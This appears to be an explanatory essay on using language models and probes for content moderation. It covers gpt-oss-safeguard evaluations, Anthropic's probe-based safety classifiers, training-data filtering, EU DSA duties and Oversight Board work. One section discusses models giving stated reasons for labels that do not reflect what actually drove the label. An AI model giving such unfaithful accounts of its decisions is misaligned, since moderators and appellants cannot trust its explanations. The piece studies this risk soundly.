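A caption in the paper describes the short-stretch probe as better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The saving is real, but in the main results the probe has a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. The uncertainty around both figures is large, so it would be safer to call the two similar. A combination seemed to work best, with the probe classifying the clear cases and Flash classifying the remaining 8% or so of prompts. The error was lower than for either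 alone, although the uncertainty was again large.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and a piece of content, reason about them in writing, and output a label. An operator can change the policy without retraining the model, so a gaming forum, for example, could ban discussion of cheating in the game without needing thousands of labelled posts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the label for every policy was right.

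| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, prompted | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column understate how accurate the models are on individual policies. With a hypothetical ten independent policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right only 48% of the time. Training the original gpt-oss models to apply policies raised their scores by more than 11 points, but their advantage over a prompted GPT-5 was small and disappeared on ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot.

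OpenAI didn't publish false-alarm rates for these tests, so an operator can't tell from the results how many harmless posts the models would remove. The results also don't show how closely the models follow an unusual policy. A high score on a typical hate speech policy could come partly from what the model would label hateful without the policy. To find out, someone would have to change the policy and check whether the labels change with it, as Mishra and colleagues did with codebooks.

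According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still label content more accurately than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about a policy also takes a lot of computing. In some recent product launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing on an internal tool of this kind. For some subjects, such as self-harm, it uses small classifiers to select the content the tool reads.

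Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that makes screening cheaper by using a linear probe to read Claude's hidden states during every conversation and pass suspicious conversations to a stronger combination of classifiers. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. An earlier system without the probe had raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the academic paper on the new system, reports that the system costs a fortieth as much as running the stronger kind of classifier on every conversation.

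A low refusal rate is not enough to show that a filter is reliable, because it doesn't count the violations the filter misses. Anthropic checked for misses by having people attack the system, but this doesn't measure what share of ordinary violations it would catch.

The savings may also be smaller for a social network. Probes add little computation on Claude or Gemini because the model already has to compute hidden states to answer the user. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. But a social network doesn't normally run a language model on every post. It would have to pay for the model to read each post before a probe could use the hidden states, though not for a written answer.

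### Filtering training data

Developers also use filters to choose which documents a new model will learn from. Wrongly removing a person's post can silence them or lose them an audience, but wrongly dropping one harmless page from billions will hardly affect the model. Missing a page could matter more if it contains dangerous instructions that few other pages contain. A developer might therefore reverse the weights in the threshold example, giving false alarms a weight of 5 and misses a weight of 50. The weighted error is then 13.7% at the higher threshold and 7.4% at the lower one, so the lower threshold is now much better for the same filter.

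False alarms can still do harm when a filter is used on training data. If the filter wrongly removes pages at random, the model can learn much the same things from the pages that remain. But a filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse, or removes every page with a reclaimed slur, could remove much of what one group of people has written. The new model would then have fewer examples of how that group uses words, and might make the same mistake if somebody later used it as a moderator. The people who wrote the removed pages are unlikely to find out and have no way to appeal. So a developer needs to check what kinds of text the filter removes, as well as how much.

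### Whether a stated reason explains the verdict

Developers can read the reasons a model writes for its labels instead of looking inside it, but those reasons may not show what the filter relies on. OpenAI says developers can review the written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard to understand how the model reaches its decisions, but it also warns, in a technical report published the same day, that this reasoning can contain "hallucinated content", including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

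The reason a model gives for a label may be a bad justification, because the post doesn't break the rule it cites, or a good justification that had nothing to do with the label. Suppose a model labels "I know where you park, so bring a helmet on Saturday" a threat and gives the sensible reason that the post mentions a time and place. If the model gives the same label after we delete "I know where you park" and "on Saturday", the time and place probably didn't produce the label, and we shouldn't use the stated reason to predict how the model will label other posts.

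The difference matters less to a moderator deciding an appeal, who has to judge whether the post breaks the rule, not why the model flagged it. A reason that points to a particular phrase can make this easier to check, and Help Net Security mentions research in which giving reasons made decisions more consistent. It also warns that human moderators accept incorrect explanations more often when the text is fluent. Showing moderators the model's reason first may therefore make their review less independent. A platform could have them judge at least some posts before seeing the reason, and compare the results.

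### The Oversight Board's project

In March 2026, Meta announced plans to use advanced AI models to moderate content. Its Oversight Board, which gives independent guidance on Meta's moderation decisions, responded that models could catch more violations, protect against wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages with little training data. The Board also worried in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* about models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights at the core of those decisions, and called for regular audits of how the models perform in practice.

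On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board began a research project meant to produce guidance for the whole industry. Its announcement, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), lists bias, invented content, and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language among the known risks. The Board asks the public how models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when systems should pass posts to people, and how to test and audit them. It will also draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system, so outsiders may not be able to check everything behind the guidance.

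An incident later that month showed that auditing how models label posts can miss other causes of wrongful removal. Meta removed the accounts of activists organising the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), a Meta spokesman blamed an automated response to a spike in the accounts' "reading" behaviour. If he was right, the error had little to do with the meaning of any post, and the article does not suggest that a language model made the decision. The Board said that the accounts should have been in Meta's cross-check programme, which would probably have prevented the removal.

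### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, doesn't require a person to approve every removal. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, an unofficial copy of part of the law, shows that Article 17 requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when a service removes or demotes somebody's content for being illegal or breaking its terms. The online commentary *Article 17* says the statement must identify the facts the service relied on and disclose any use of automated decision-making. Unfaithful explanations could therefore be a legal problem as well as a technical one. If a model labels a post because of one phrase but its explanation cites another, the statement may not identify the facts behind the decision.

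Article 20, which Prighter also reproduces, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and doesn't allow automated systems to make them alone. In the forum example, the platform could lawfully have let a model remove the post about the helmet, but not decide the appeal alone. A model may still help with the appeal, so the protection depends on how carefully the staff check its work.

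Article 42, in the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, also requires very large platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language in which they use it. A high average could otherwise hide poor results in a language with few speakers. The platforms must also report how many people work on moderation in each language.

A right to appeal is of little use if the person who wrote the post can't supply the missing context. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram couldn't explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta has since made a binding commitment to add, within four months, a text box and the option to attach up to three files.
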